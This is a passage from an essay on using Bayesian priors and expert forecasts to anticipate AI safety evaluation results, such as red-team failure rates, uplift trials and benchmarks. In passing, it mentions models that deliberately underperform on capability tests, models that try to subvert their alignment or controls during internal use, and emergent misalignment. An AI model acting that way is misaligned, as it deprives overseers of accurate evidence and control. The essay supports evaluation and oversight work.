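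Bayesians also reject a general ban on using the same data for two purposes. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, discuss climate scientists who used humidity records to estimate how strongly the climate responds to human and natural influences, then used the same records to argue that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. Steele and Werndl show that a single Bayesian update can do both jobs, because it changes the probability of every detailed version of a model and therefore of the model as a whole. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Rejoinder*, point out that computing both the mean and the variance of a posterior is not using the data twice. With the copied prior, by contrast, the analyst multiplies by the same likelihood twice, which Bayes' rule does not permit.

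Fixing a prior early and then leaving it alone is still difficult in practice, because the prior's effects depend on the data. The main example in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) is a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the others. A seemingly cautious flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls hardly varies between human populations, and a prior that reflects this reduces the best estimate of the difference to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The same flat prior would have done little harm in a study of larger differences.

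The red-team example has the same feature. The two experts described earlier both expected a 5% success rate, one loosely (Beta(1, 19)) and the other firmly (Beta(10, 190)). After 12 successes in 200 attempts, their averages are 5.9% and 5.5%, so it hardly matters whose prior the analyst used. If the red team had never succeeded, the averages would be 0.45% and 2.5%. A developer might well treat those two figures differently, and would then need to know how firmly each expert held her 5% estimate.

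Gelman and colleagues explicitly decline to take this as permission to choose the prior after seeing the result. They advise working out what data a prior would lead one to expect (its *prior predictive distribution*) and asking whether those data look reasonable. An interviewer can do this while the result is still hidden. She can tell the expert that there will be 200 attempts by a certain kind of attacker, and show what the expert's prior would imply after 0, 12 or 60 successes. The expert needs to know the test's design to do this well, but not its result.

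### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long had a version of this dispute, mostly about theories. In the 1840s, William Whewell gave special weight to a theory's successful predictions, while John Stuart Mill thought they impressed only the ignorant. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the definitions most philosophers now use. A theory *accommodates* an observation if somebody designed the theory to fit it, and *predicts* the observation if the theory fits without having been designed to. Earlier writers defined the difference by whether the theory or the observation came first. On the newer definition, a theory can predict something people have known for decades, as long as nobody used that fact to build the theory.

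Most positions that philosophers now defend are forms of weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is valuable because it is a sign of something else that matters. Philosophers disagree about what that something else is.

Patrick Maher argues that successful prediction is a sign of a reliable method. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) describes a person who watches 99 coin tosses, reads back the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Nobody would give that prediction more than about an even chance of being right. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. People Maher asked were nearly certain that this person would be right about the last toss too. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who thinks reliable predictors of coin tosses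 are extremely rare should conclude that this person is one.

A forecast of a red-team result is much weaker evidence, but it works the same way. Suppose a knowledgeable expert would come within two percentage points of the true result half the time, while someone picking a rate at random between 0 and 100% would do so about 4% of the time. A forecast that close multiplies the odds that the forecaster is knowledgeable by about 12. If both people had seen the result first, both could come that close every time, and the odds would not change.

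Maher proves that prediction has this advantage only under certain conditions, one of which is that the observer is unsure how reliable the method is. If she already knows that a panel guesses at random, or that it is infallible, she learns nothing about its reliability from a correct forecast. Marc Lange, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, changes the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now it makes little difference whether the person predicted the sequence or watched it, because everyone can see the pattern. Similarly, the date of an expert's prior matters less if she shows in full how she reached it, and most if she gives only a number.

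John Worrall argues that whether the theory or the data came first doesn't matter in itself, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) he treats Maher's account as a less well formulated version of his own. He cares instead about whether someone needed the data to set a number that the theory had left open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't give the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it from the light and dark bands the lamp produces in an experiment, but those bands then support the completed theory only if there are separate reasons to believe that light is a wave.

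This applies to the red team example, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and leaves that chance unspecified. The total of 12 successes puts it at about 6%, but doesn't support the assumption that it is the same for every attempt, because any total would have yielded a rate. An expert who says afterwards that she "always thought it was about 6%" hasn't shown that the rate would be the same for a more patient attacker. Steele and Werndl warn against turning Worrall's idea into a universal rule, since data used to estimate a model's parameters can still favour that model over a rival.

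Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect the dispute to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a particular set of data along with its real pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it does nothing to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before she starts. If both theories are known and a statistician can score them for fit and simplicity, it doesn't matter how much of the data each of them saw beforehand. If the theories or the methods behind them are unknown, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, because it suggests that she did not overfit.

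Experts often explain test results in ways that may overfit. After reading about the 12 successes, a specialist might say that the AI model fails when a conversation is long, mentions chemistry and switches language halfway through. That explanation could fit all 12 successes but none of the next 12. She can check it without running a new test by hiding some of the old data from herself. Statisticians do this systematically in *cross-validation*, where they leave out one observation at a time, fit a model to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing one. Steele and Werndl give an example with six observations. The more complicated of two models necessarily fits all six at least as well, but its predictions of the hidden observation are off by 19.0 on average, compared with 13.8 for the simpler model. All six observations existed from the start, but the test works because each model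 was fitted without the observation it had to predict.

However, Dellsén notes that a scientist who has publicly made a prediction has a motive to bend the data to fit it, perhaps without realising, while one who fits a theory to existing data does not. He doesn't claim that this makes accommodation better overall. In an AI evaluation, a developer who has announced that a safeguard will hold might be inclined to score a borderline answer as a refusal. That is a reason to have one group forecast the result and another grade the attempts, or to finish the grading before anyone makes a forecast.

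### Old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a problem that looks like the reverse of double counting. Garber quotes it at length in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A Bayesian who is certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1, and its probability is still 1 if she supposes that the theory is true. Bayes' rule then leaves the theory's probability unchanged. It seems to follow that old evidence can never support a new theory, a conclusion Glymour called absurd.

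An expert who knows the red team's result is in the same position. For her, the probability that the team succeeded 12 times is 1 whatever the true failure rate, so updating consistently on that result doesn't change her belief. The analyst double counts the result by combining the belief of someone who knows it with the likelihood suited to someone who doesn't.

An obvious solution is to ask what a person would have believed if she had not known the evidence. Garber thinks something like this can explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for Einstein's theory, even though it no longer makes anyone more confident. He admits that the details need work. It is unclear what probability she would have given the evidence if not 1, or how her other beliefs would have differed.

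Those details are hard to settle for Mercury, because physicists had been puzzling over its orbit for decades and nobody can say what they would have thought otherwise. They are much easier to settle for a red-team result that the expert read last week, since little else she believes depends on it. What she would have expected therefore has a reasonably definite answer in principle, but people are poor at finding it by introspection, as Fischhoff's students were. Her colleague with the records of ten earlier models doesn't have to rely on introspection, because other people can inspect his calculation and confirm that it doesn't use the new result.

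Garber also argues that this solution doesn't explain why Einstein himself became more confident in 1915. His answer is that a scientist can learn that a theory implies evidence she already had. An ideal Bayesian would have seen every implication at once, but people have to work them out. But a scientist who designed the theory to produce the evidence learns nothing new when it does.

The distinction is useful for judging experts who become more confident after a test. Suppose a specialist has long held a theory about how safeguards wear down over a conversation. After the red team reports, she works through the theory for the first time and finds that it implies the observed failure rate of about 6% for this attacker. She can reasonably trust the theory more, unless she adjusted it until it gave 6%. An interviewer would have to ask how she did the calculation, since her confidence might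 look the same in either case.

### Independence from the result

An expert can form her prior after the result exists, but the prior must not depend on chance variation in the test. If the true failure rate is 6%, the red team might succeed 9 times or 16 times in 200 attempts, and the expert should state the same prior in either case. If she is good at forecasting, her prior will still tend to agree with the result, because both reflect the true rate. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true rate is fixed, the result gives no further information about her prior.

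Eliciting the forecast first usually keeps it independent of the results, since a result that doesn't exist yet can't influence anybody. But an early date doesn't guarantee independence. If a panel states its priors halfway through the red team's work, after hearing how the first 100 attempts went, its answers may already reflect half of the data. An engineer who knows how earlier snapshots of the model scored can still give a proper prior for the final test, provided that the analyst doesn't later add the earlier scores to the final ones.

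Outcome-blinding can secure independence just as well as precedence. In a note to his paper, Maher counts a subject's guesses about coin tosses as predictions even when the tosses have already taken place and only the experimenter knows the results. But he also shows that an experimenter who knows how the last toss landed could use that knowledge to decide whether to ask for a prediction or show the subject the earlier tosses. The choice of experiment would then carry information about the outcome. The same can happen when a developer who has seen the scores chooses a panel's questions. Blinding is even better than precedence in one respect. If the red team has finished and locked its records before the panel meets, nobody can adjust the grading to suit the panel's forecast, which deals with Dellsén's worry.

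Keynes and the Bayesians are therefore right that a prior written after the result is known can be good, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it is. They can check a time stamp, or who had access to a file, far more easily than whether an expert managed to ignore a number she had read. This is a good reason to require one of these checks when the expert offers only her judgement, but a weaker reason when she offers a calculation that others can repeat.

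It is still reasonable to ask experts what they believe once they know the result. An expert who started with Beta(1, 19) and updated correctly on the 12 successes in 200 attempts believes Beta(13, 207), with a mean of 5.9%, and a developer can use that figure directly in deciding whether to release the model. But if five such experts have read the same report and an analyst multiplies their beliefs together as though they were independent, she counts the 200 attempts as 1,000.

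The posterior from one test can be the prior for the next. If the red team makes another 200 attempts on the same model under the same conditions and succeeds 9 times, the analyst can count each new attempt once by adding the 9 successes and 191 failures to the expert's tallies. This gives Beta(22, 398), with a mean of 5.2%.

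## Which AI evaluation results can be forecast before release

A forecaster needs to know how a test works without knowing its result, which is much easier for some kinds of evaluation than for others. A developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, so it may have a score almost as soon as the model exists. An uplift trial can take months, and some failures appear only once the public is using the model. Companies rarely publish when they ran their tests, so the last column of the table gives rough estimates.

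| Evaluation | What people can fix in advance | When the result first exists | Who has it first | Gap before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Questions, scoring, settings | When the developer tests an early snapshot | Developer | Weeks or months |
| Dangerous-capability test | Tasks, tools, attempts, testers' hours | On early snapshots, then on the near-final model | Developer or outside evaluator | Days to weeks |
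| Uplift trial | Tasks, groups, number of participants, measure of success | After weeks or months of work by participants | The team running the trial | Often none, because the model is already public |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Target behaviour, attacker, attempts, grading | Once the safeguards are in place | Red team and developer | Days to weeks |
| Open-ended search for new misbehaviour | Effort, severity classes, list of known failures | Whenever somebody finds something | Whoever finds it | Unpredictable |
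| Misbehaviour after deployment | Definition, type of conversation, period | After release | Developer | None |

### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

Benchmarks are the easiest evaluations to turn into forecasting questions because the test items and scoring already exist. There would be little dispute about how to resolve a question such as "What share of the Virology Capabilities Test will the company's next model answer correctly, on one attempt and without web search?" Getting the forecast early enough is harder, because staff who have tested snapshots during training may know roughly how the final model will score before outsiders know it exists. Even then, a panel can give outcome-blinded forecasts if none of its members has seen a snapshot's score.

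Developers have found it hard to predict a model's capabilities before training it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called such prediction "like a fun guessing game for us". They add that evaluators might earn trust in their forecasts by building a track record, but that no such record existed in 2024. Benchmarks are the obvious place to build one, because they are cheap to run and every major release produces new scores.

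Forecast questions about dangerous-capability tests need more careful wording, because the score depends on how hard the testers try. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' capabilities could raise their scores. A question should therefore specify the tools, the number of attempts and the testers' hours. Otherwise, forecasters who agree about the model may give different numbers because one assumes a weekend of testing and another assumes six months. A low score, even if correctly forecast, doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the testers may not know the best methods, or the model may deliberately underperform.

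Outside evaluators often see preliminary results before the final ones. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and then launch candidates. Assessors who have scored an early checkpoint know far more about the launch model than those who haven't, so analysts should report these assessors' forecasts separately.

Some evaluation results can still be forecast after a model's release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers and three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. When METR tests a public model by itself, the result doesn't exist until it runs the test, so a panel can still make a prospective forecast, even if its members have read the developer's own scores.

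### Uplift trials

Uplift trials give forecasters the most time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people working alone, the AI working alone and people working with the AI. Its main measure is the uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement.

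Forecasters can start from the results of past trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine, five of which reported ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5. The other four published no ratio and found no significant effect. Results depend on the trial's design as well as the model. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a ratio of 2.1 in a trial where participants drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons, but a later Anthropic trial of the same kind found a ratio of 1.5 for that model. A forecaster could not have chosen between those figures from the model's name alone.

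The ratio is also a poor forecasting target when few people succeed. The percentages from the Active Site trial imply that about four people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had the internet alone. That is a ratio of 0.79, and two more successes in the first group would have raised it to 1.18. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio can be infinite. Forecasters should instead give a completion rate for each group, from which an analyst can calculate the ratio.

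Vaccaro and colleagues note that frontier models advance from week to week, while a large trial can take months. A trial that finishes after the model's release can't inform the release decision, but a panel has months to forecast the result if the organisers don't show the panel how participants are progressing. As a stopgap, Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula to earlier trials, using it to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial if the estimate passes a set threshold. This estimate is also a forecast, and a panel could make its own for comparison.

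### Red-teaming and the failures nobody has described

When a red team attacks a known safeguard, forecasters can forecast the rate at which it fails, as in the example of 200 attempts. The question should specify the task, the attacker and the version of the system. The version matters because the developer may patch a weakness as soon as the team finds it.

A red-teaming campaign with a fixed number of attempts produces a success rate, though only for that attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was therefore too pessimistic about such campaigns when it concluded, after a workshop in December 2024, that red-teaming as then practised could not quantify a model's dangers and had no agreed best practice. It also suggests attacking a version of the model without its safeguards for comparison. Forecasters could then predict a rate for each version, and if they were wrong,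 an analyst could see whether they had misjudged the model or the safeguards.

The results of open-ended red-teaming are the hardest to forecast, because the team looks for any misbehaviour it can find, and forecasters can't give a probability for a failure that nobody has described. Emergent misalignment was such a failure until researchers came across it. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about AI systems that act on their own, because these may notice ways of causing harm that people have missed.

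Forecasters can still predict some features of what a search will find. They can say how many distinct failures the team will report, or how many will fall into the most serious of several severity classes. They can also give a probability that the team will find at least one new type of failure that occurs more often than some set frequency, such as 1% of conversations. (OpenAI has registered a test for new misbehaviour, which belongs with the statistical forecasts discussed later.)

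The answer to the question about new types depends on how hard the team looks. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has one unlisted failure, which would appear in 1% of attempts. The chance that 200 independent attempts reveal it at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

so she should give about 35% to the team finding it. If the failure would appear in only 0.1% of attempts, the team would find it 18% of the time, and her forecast should be about 7%. A question that doesn't state the number of attempts mixes her opinion of the model with her guess about the team's budget.

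She can use the same numbers to work out how much an unsuccessful search should reassure her. If 200 attempts reveal nothing, her belief in the 1% failure should fall from 40% to about 8%, but her belief in the 0.1% failure only to about 35%. These figures are only a guide, because real attackers don't try things at random. CSET notes more generally that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does.

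To decide whether a failure is new, the organiser should also list the known types before the search begins, and people who haven't seen the forecasts should judge whether each finding fits one of them. They should then measure how often each new failure occurs in fresh conversations. The team may have noticed the failure because it happened to appear unusually often, so its frequency in the conversations where they found it will tend to be too high.

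CSET observes that companies already make predictions when they plan a red-teaming exercise, because they choose testers and scenarios according to the harms they expect. Asking for probabilities makes those expectations explicit. It also gives planners a reason to include an "anything else" category, and a high probability there would suggest that the scenarios were too narrow.

### Misbehaviour after deployment

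The public can't encounter a failure until it has the model, so any forecast of the public failure rate made before release is prospective. But it may never be possible to grade the forecast, because the developer holds the conversation records and may not publish the rate. The developer may also change the safeguards soon after release, or decide not to release the model after reading an alarming forecast. A good question therefore covers a short period and states its conditions. An example is "If the developer releases the model with its current safeguards, what share of coding sessions will its monitor flag in the first 30 days?"

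Some of this evidence exists before release, because the company's own staff use new models first. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them during internal use. Staff who have seen records of such attempts can still forecast what the public will experience.

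### What outsiders can see

OpenAI says outside evaluators have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each began letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

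OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

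Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and examine a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

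Evaluators who have read a company's results are better placed to oversee other people's forecasts than to make their own. They can confirm that a forecast arrived before a test began and that the company reported the right figure afterwards. They can still forecast work they haven't started. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This is an open-ended search of the kind described above, and an outside panel could predict how many new types of failure METR will find.

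An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that the arrangement had become a licensing system in practice. Thirty days is long enough to collect forecasts. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials record any expectations before they test a model.

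### What rules and company policies ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring forecasts. The safety and security chapter of the July 2025 version asks a company to define risk tiers and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The code also mentions expert panels and forecasts of general trends as ways to gather information about a risk. But a company can meet these provisions without predicting the result of any particular test.

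Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff were to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and better methods of eliciting a model's capabilities would improve its results before the next full round of tests. They would make these forecasts after one test and before another, but did not have to give a probability distribution that could be scored. Expectations can still have consequences under such a policy. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

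Company policies also contain implicit forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual plan, in which a developer tests for milder abilities that it expects to appear before the dangerous ones, and stops to add precautions when it finds them. This works only if the milder abilities appear first, and early enough for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions. A developer could do part of this by publishing its estimate of the probability that a model will pass the test for a dangerous ability without first passing the test for the milder one.

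In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, one of which was assessing a model's risks before training it, based on forecasts of its capabilities. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible. From the answers, Uuk and colleagues drew up a list of eight priority measures, which included risk assessment before deployment but not before training.

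### Practical obstacles

A panel that first hears about a model a week before launch will have little time to make forecasts. An organiser can avoid some of the rush by asking about a company's next major model before its name is public. The organiser can then reuse the same questions for each release and compare the panel's accuracy over time.

If the model is secret, the organiser can ask conditional questions, such as what failure rate a forecaster would expect from a model that scores between 50% and 60% on a named public benchmark. Once the score is known, the analyst uses the answer for that range. If the forecasts need to stay secret, the panel can publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the forecast document that doesn't reveal its contents. When the panel later publishes the document, anyone can check that it produces the same code. The document should include some random text,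 because otherwise an outsider could try likely forecasts until one produced the published code.

Grading the forecasts also requires somebody to disclose the results, which companies may resist. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The published figure may then describe the repaired system, so question writers should specify that the first measurement counts.

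Questions about broad conclusions are more likely to remain answerable after redaction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But broad conclusions can be too vague to grade. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that, after seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged it "plausible" that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A 70% forecast of that event could not be scored on such an answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more generally that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute.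 Writing a gradable question would force a company to make at least one such claim.

Forecast questions can also reveal hazardous information. Asking whether a model can complete a certain step in making a pathogen, for example, may tell readers which step matters. The organiser can describe the field, the difficulty and how well human experts do without revealing the task, but forecasters who know less about a task should give wider ranges, so their forecasts will be less precise. For uplift trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep the plans in access-controlled repositories and have independent reviewers check them before data collection begins. Forecasts could go into the same repositories, and vetted forecasters could read the full plans.

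Also, few people understand both a field such as virology and the latest AI models, and some of them work for the developers or evaluators who see results first. An organiser should ask each person which test results they have seen, rather than excluding everyone with inside knowledge, because a biologist who knows a model's virology score may know nothing about its cybersecurity results. Superforecasters can fill some of the remaining places if specialists explain the test to them.

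Every additional person who knows about an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A panel's organiser doesn't need the results and is safer without them. The wording of a question can also leak information, as when a developer that has seen the result asks whether the failure rate will exceed 12%. Asking forecasters for a probability distribution over the failure rate avoids giving them that clue.

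Developers' forecasts of their own results are worth collecting because developers know the most about the model. But a developer has a stake in the result, so an outside team should grade the test, and the company's forecasts should be kept separate from the panel's. A company could also publish only the forecasts that came out right, so it should give the full list to an outside evaluator before testing starts.

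## Turning an expert's view into a prior distribution

A specialist who is asked how safe a new model is will probably answer in words, such as "Fairly robust, but somebody will get through eventually." Nobody can score that answer or update it with a test result. To get a prior distribution from her, an organiser has to ask about something specific, collect a few numbers, fit a curve to them, and show her what the curve implies so that she can correct it.

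### Writing a question that can be settled

Two experts who agree completely about a company's next model could answer 99% and 1% when asked, "How likely is the model to be jailbroken?", because they interpret the question differently. The first may mean the chance that anyone ever succeeds, and the second the chance that an ordinary user succeeds on one attempt. In the example of 200 attempts, the organiser could instead ask, "In what share of the attempts will the red team obtain an answer that the safeguards should block?" and specify the details as follows.

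| Detail | Vague question | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "The next model" | The version on sale on launch day, with its safeguards on |
| Task set | Any misuse | Requests picked at random from a sealed list of 1,000 |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | 200, each in a new conversation |
| Tools and effort | Not stated | One named attack program, 30 messages per attempt, no learning between attempts |
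| Grader | Not stated | Two specialists who haven't seen the forecasts, and a third if they disagree |
| Success | "Jailbroken" | The answer contains every item on a written checklist |

The question should also say when it becomes void, for example if the company cancels the test.

Picking requests at random also makes the chance of success the same on every attempt, as the example assumes. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives each question in a benchmark its own probability of success and treats a model's performance as an average of these. If each attempt uses a fresh random request, that average is the chance of success on every attempt. If the red team instead tried 20 requests ten times each, the result would depend heavily on which 20 it had chosen.

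Even careful organisers can leave elicitation questions underspecified. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with a language model's help if a given task was the hardest the model could solve. The experts disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. They also wanted to know how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers had to discard answers from two people who had misread the question.

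*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper also from SaferAI, fills one of these gaps. It defines being able to solve a task as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, and specifies that a model that can do so can also solve easier tasks but mostly fails at harder ones. An organiser can find other gaps with little effort by asking two outsiders to restate the question in their own words before any expert sees it.

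### The rate in the test and the rate in the world

The repaired question covers only one attack program and one list of requests. After release, the model will face people with other aims. Most will give up quickly, but a few will keep trying for months and share what they learn. Two experts who both expect the program to succeed in 2% of its attempts might therefore disagree about the public's success rate, with one expecting 0.5% and the other 5%.

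An organiser should ask experts to forecast both the rate on the test and the rate in the world. Forecasts of the test rate can be scored within weeks and would show who understands the test, but not how much danger they expect. A release decision depends on the rate in the world, but the company may never publish it, so those forecasts might never be scored. If experts forecast only the world rate, an analyst could not use the test result to update their forecasts without guessing how each expert thinks the two rates are related.

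Asking for both also records how much each expert trusts the test. If an expert writes 2% for both and the program then succeeds in 15% of its attempts, she can't easily say later that everyone knew the test was unrealistic.

### Fitting a curve to two numbers

Suppose an expert's median for the failure probability θ in the test is 1.4%, so she thinks θ is equally likely to be above or below that. Her 95th percentile is 5.9%, so she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that θ is higher. The analyst needs a beta distribution with this median and 95th percentile.

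It is easiest to try a = 1 first, because the probability that θ lies below some value x is then simply 1 − (1 − x)^b. Each of her answers gives a value for b:

median: 1 − 0.986^b = 0.50, so b ≈ 49.2

95th percentile: 1 − 0.941^b = 0.95, so b ≈ 49.3

The two values of b nearly agree, so Beta(1, 49) fits. Its mean is 1/50, or 2%, which is higher than the median because the curve has a long tail of high rates. If the two values had been far apart, the analyst would have needed a different a. With a = 2, for example, a median of 1.4% would put the 95th percentile at only 3.9%. In practice, the analyst uses a computer to search for a and b together.

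Two answers are just enough to determine a beta distribution, so they can't reveal a mistake. Mikkola and colleagues therefore favour asking for more answers than are needed to determine the curve, and fitting a compromise curve if the answers conflict. Under Beta(1, 49), there is a 25% chance that θ is below 0.6%. If the expert instead gives a 25% chance that θ is below 1%, either the curve has the wrong shape or she should reconsider one of her answers.

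SaferAI's method asks for the same information differently. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. If she is 90% confident in a range from 0.1% to 5.9%, and thinks the remaining 10% is split evenly above and below that range, she has described almost the same curve.

The analyst chose the beta distribution, and other curves can fit the same answers. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, a paper on software for eliciting priors, warn that an expert's answers usually leave a set of equally good priors. For example, a curve that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale can have the same median and 95th percentile as Beta(1, 49). Nothing the expert has said so far favours either curve, but the bell-shaped one implies a 14% chance that the red team never succeeds in 200 attempts, whereas Beta(1, 49) implies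 20%.

### Showing the expert what she has implied

An analyst chooses between such curves by showing the expert the results each one predicts. For Beta(1, 49), the chance of no successes in 200 attempts is 49/(49 + 200), or 19.7%. The full prior predictive distribution follows.

| Successes in 200 attempts | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7% |
| 1 or 2 | 28.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 25.2% |
| 6 to 9 | 15.8% |
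| 10 to 19 | 9.7% |
| 20 or more | 1.0% |

She may object to the first row. Perhaps every safeguard she has worked on failed at least once in 200 attempts, so a one-in-five chance of no successes seems far too high to her. She could then raise her median to 2.1% and keep her 95th percentile at 5.9%. The best fit becomes Beta(2, 78), which implies only an 8% chance of no successes. Her original two numbers did not match her beliefs about very low rates, and she noticed this only when she saw them as counts.

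Bockting and Bürkner treat this review as a regular stage of elicitation, after which the analyst may have to ask again. They also point out that experts usually find observable results easier to discuss than model parameters, but that answers about results often narrow down the prior less. It therefore makes sense to ask for θ first and then check it against the counts. In the example, the expert looks at the table, accepts the one chance in five, and keeps Beta(1, 49).

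### When the capability may be absent

A different problem arises in tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose the 200 attempts are instead a model's attempts at a simulated break-in to a company's network, and θ is its success rate. The expert thinks the model may be unable to do this at all. Beta(1, 49) can't express that, because it spreads her belief over all possible rates and gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero.

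She can instead put half her belief on a rate of zero and spread the other half according to Beta(1, 49). If the model then fails all 200 times, the result was certain under the first possibility and had a 19.7% chance under the second. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the capability is absent:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.197) ≈ 84%.

A single real success would reduce it to nothing.

The 84% depends heavily on her starting probability of one half. The 200 failures multiply the odds that the capability is absent by about five, whatever the odds were before. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the model would still succeed at least once in another 10,000 attempts.

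| Probability of absence before the test | After 200 failures | Chance of a success in the next 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 36% | 62% |
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 98% | 2% |

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Here that habit would make a likely future success look unlikely, so the organiser should ask what supports the figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, contrast two kinds of reasoning about safety software. An engineer may think that a system is so simple, and so thoroughly checked, that its designers could have got it completely right, or that it is too complex to be perfect but will rarely fail. Only the first belief is a reason to put weight on a failure rate of exactly zero. An expert could likewise reasonably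 give some weight to zero if a model lacks a tool that the break-in requires, but would have much less reason to do so for the safeguards of a general-purpose chatbot.

The answer also depends on how often she expects the model to succeed if it has the capability. If she had used Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%, the 200 failures would have raised her probability that the capability is absent only from 50% to 55%. A model that succeeds so rarely would probably fail 200 times anyway.

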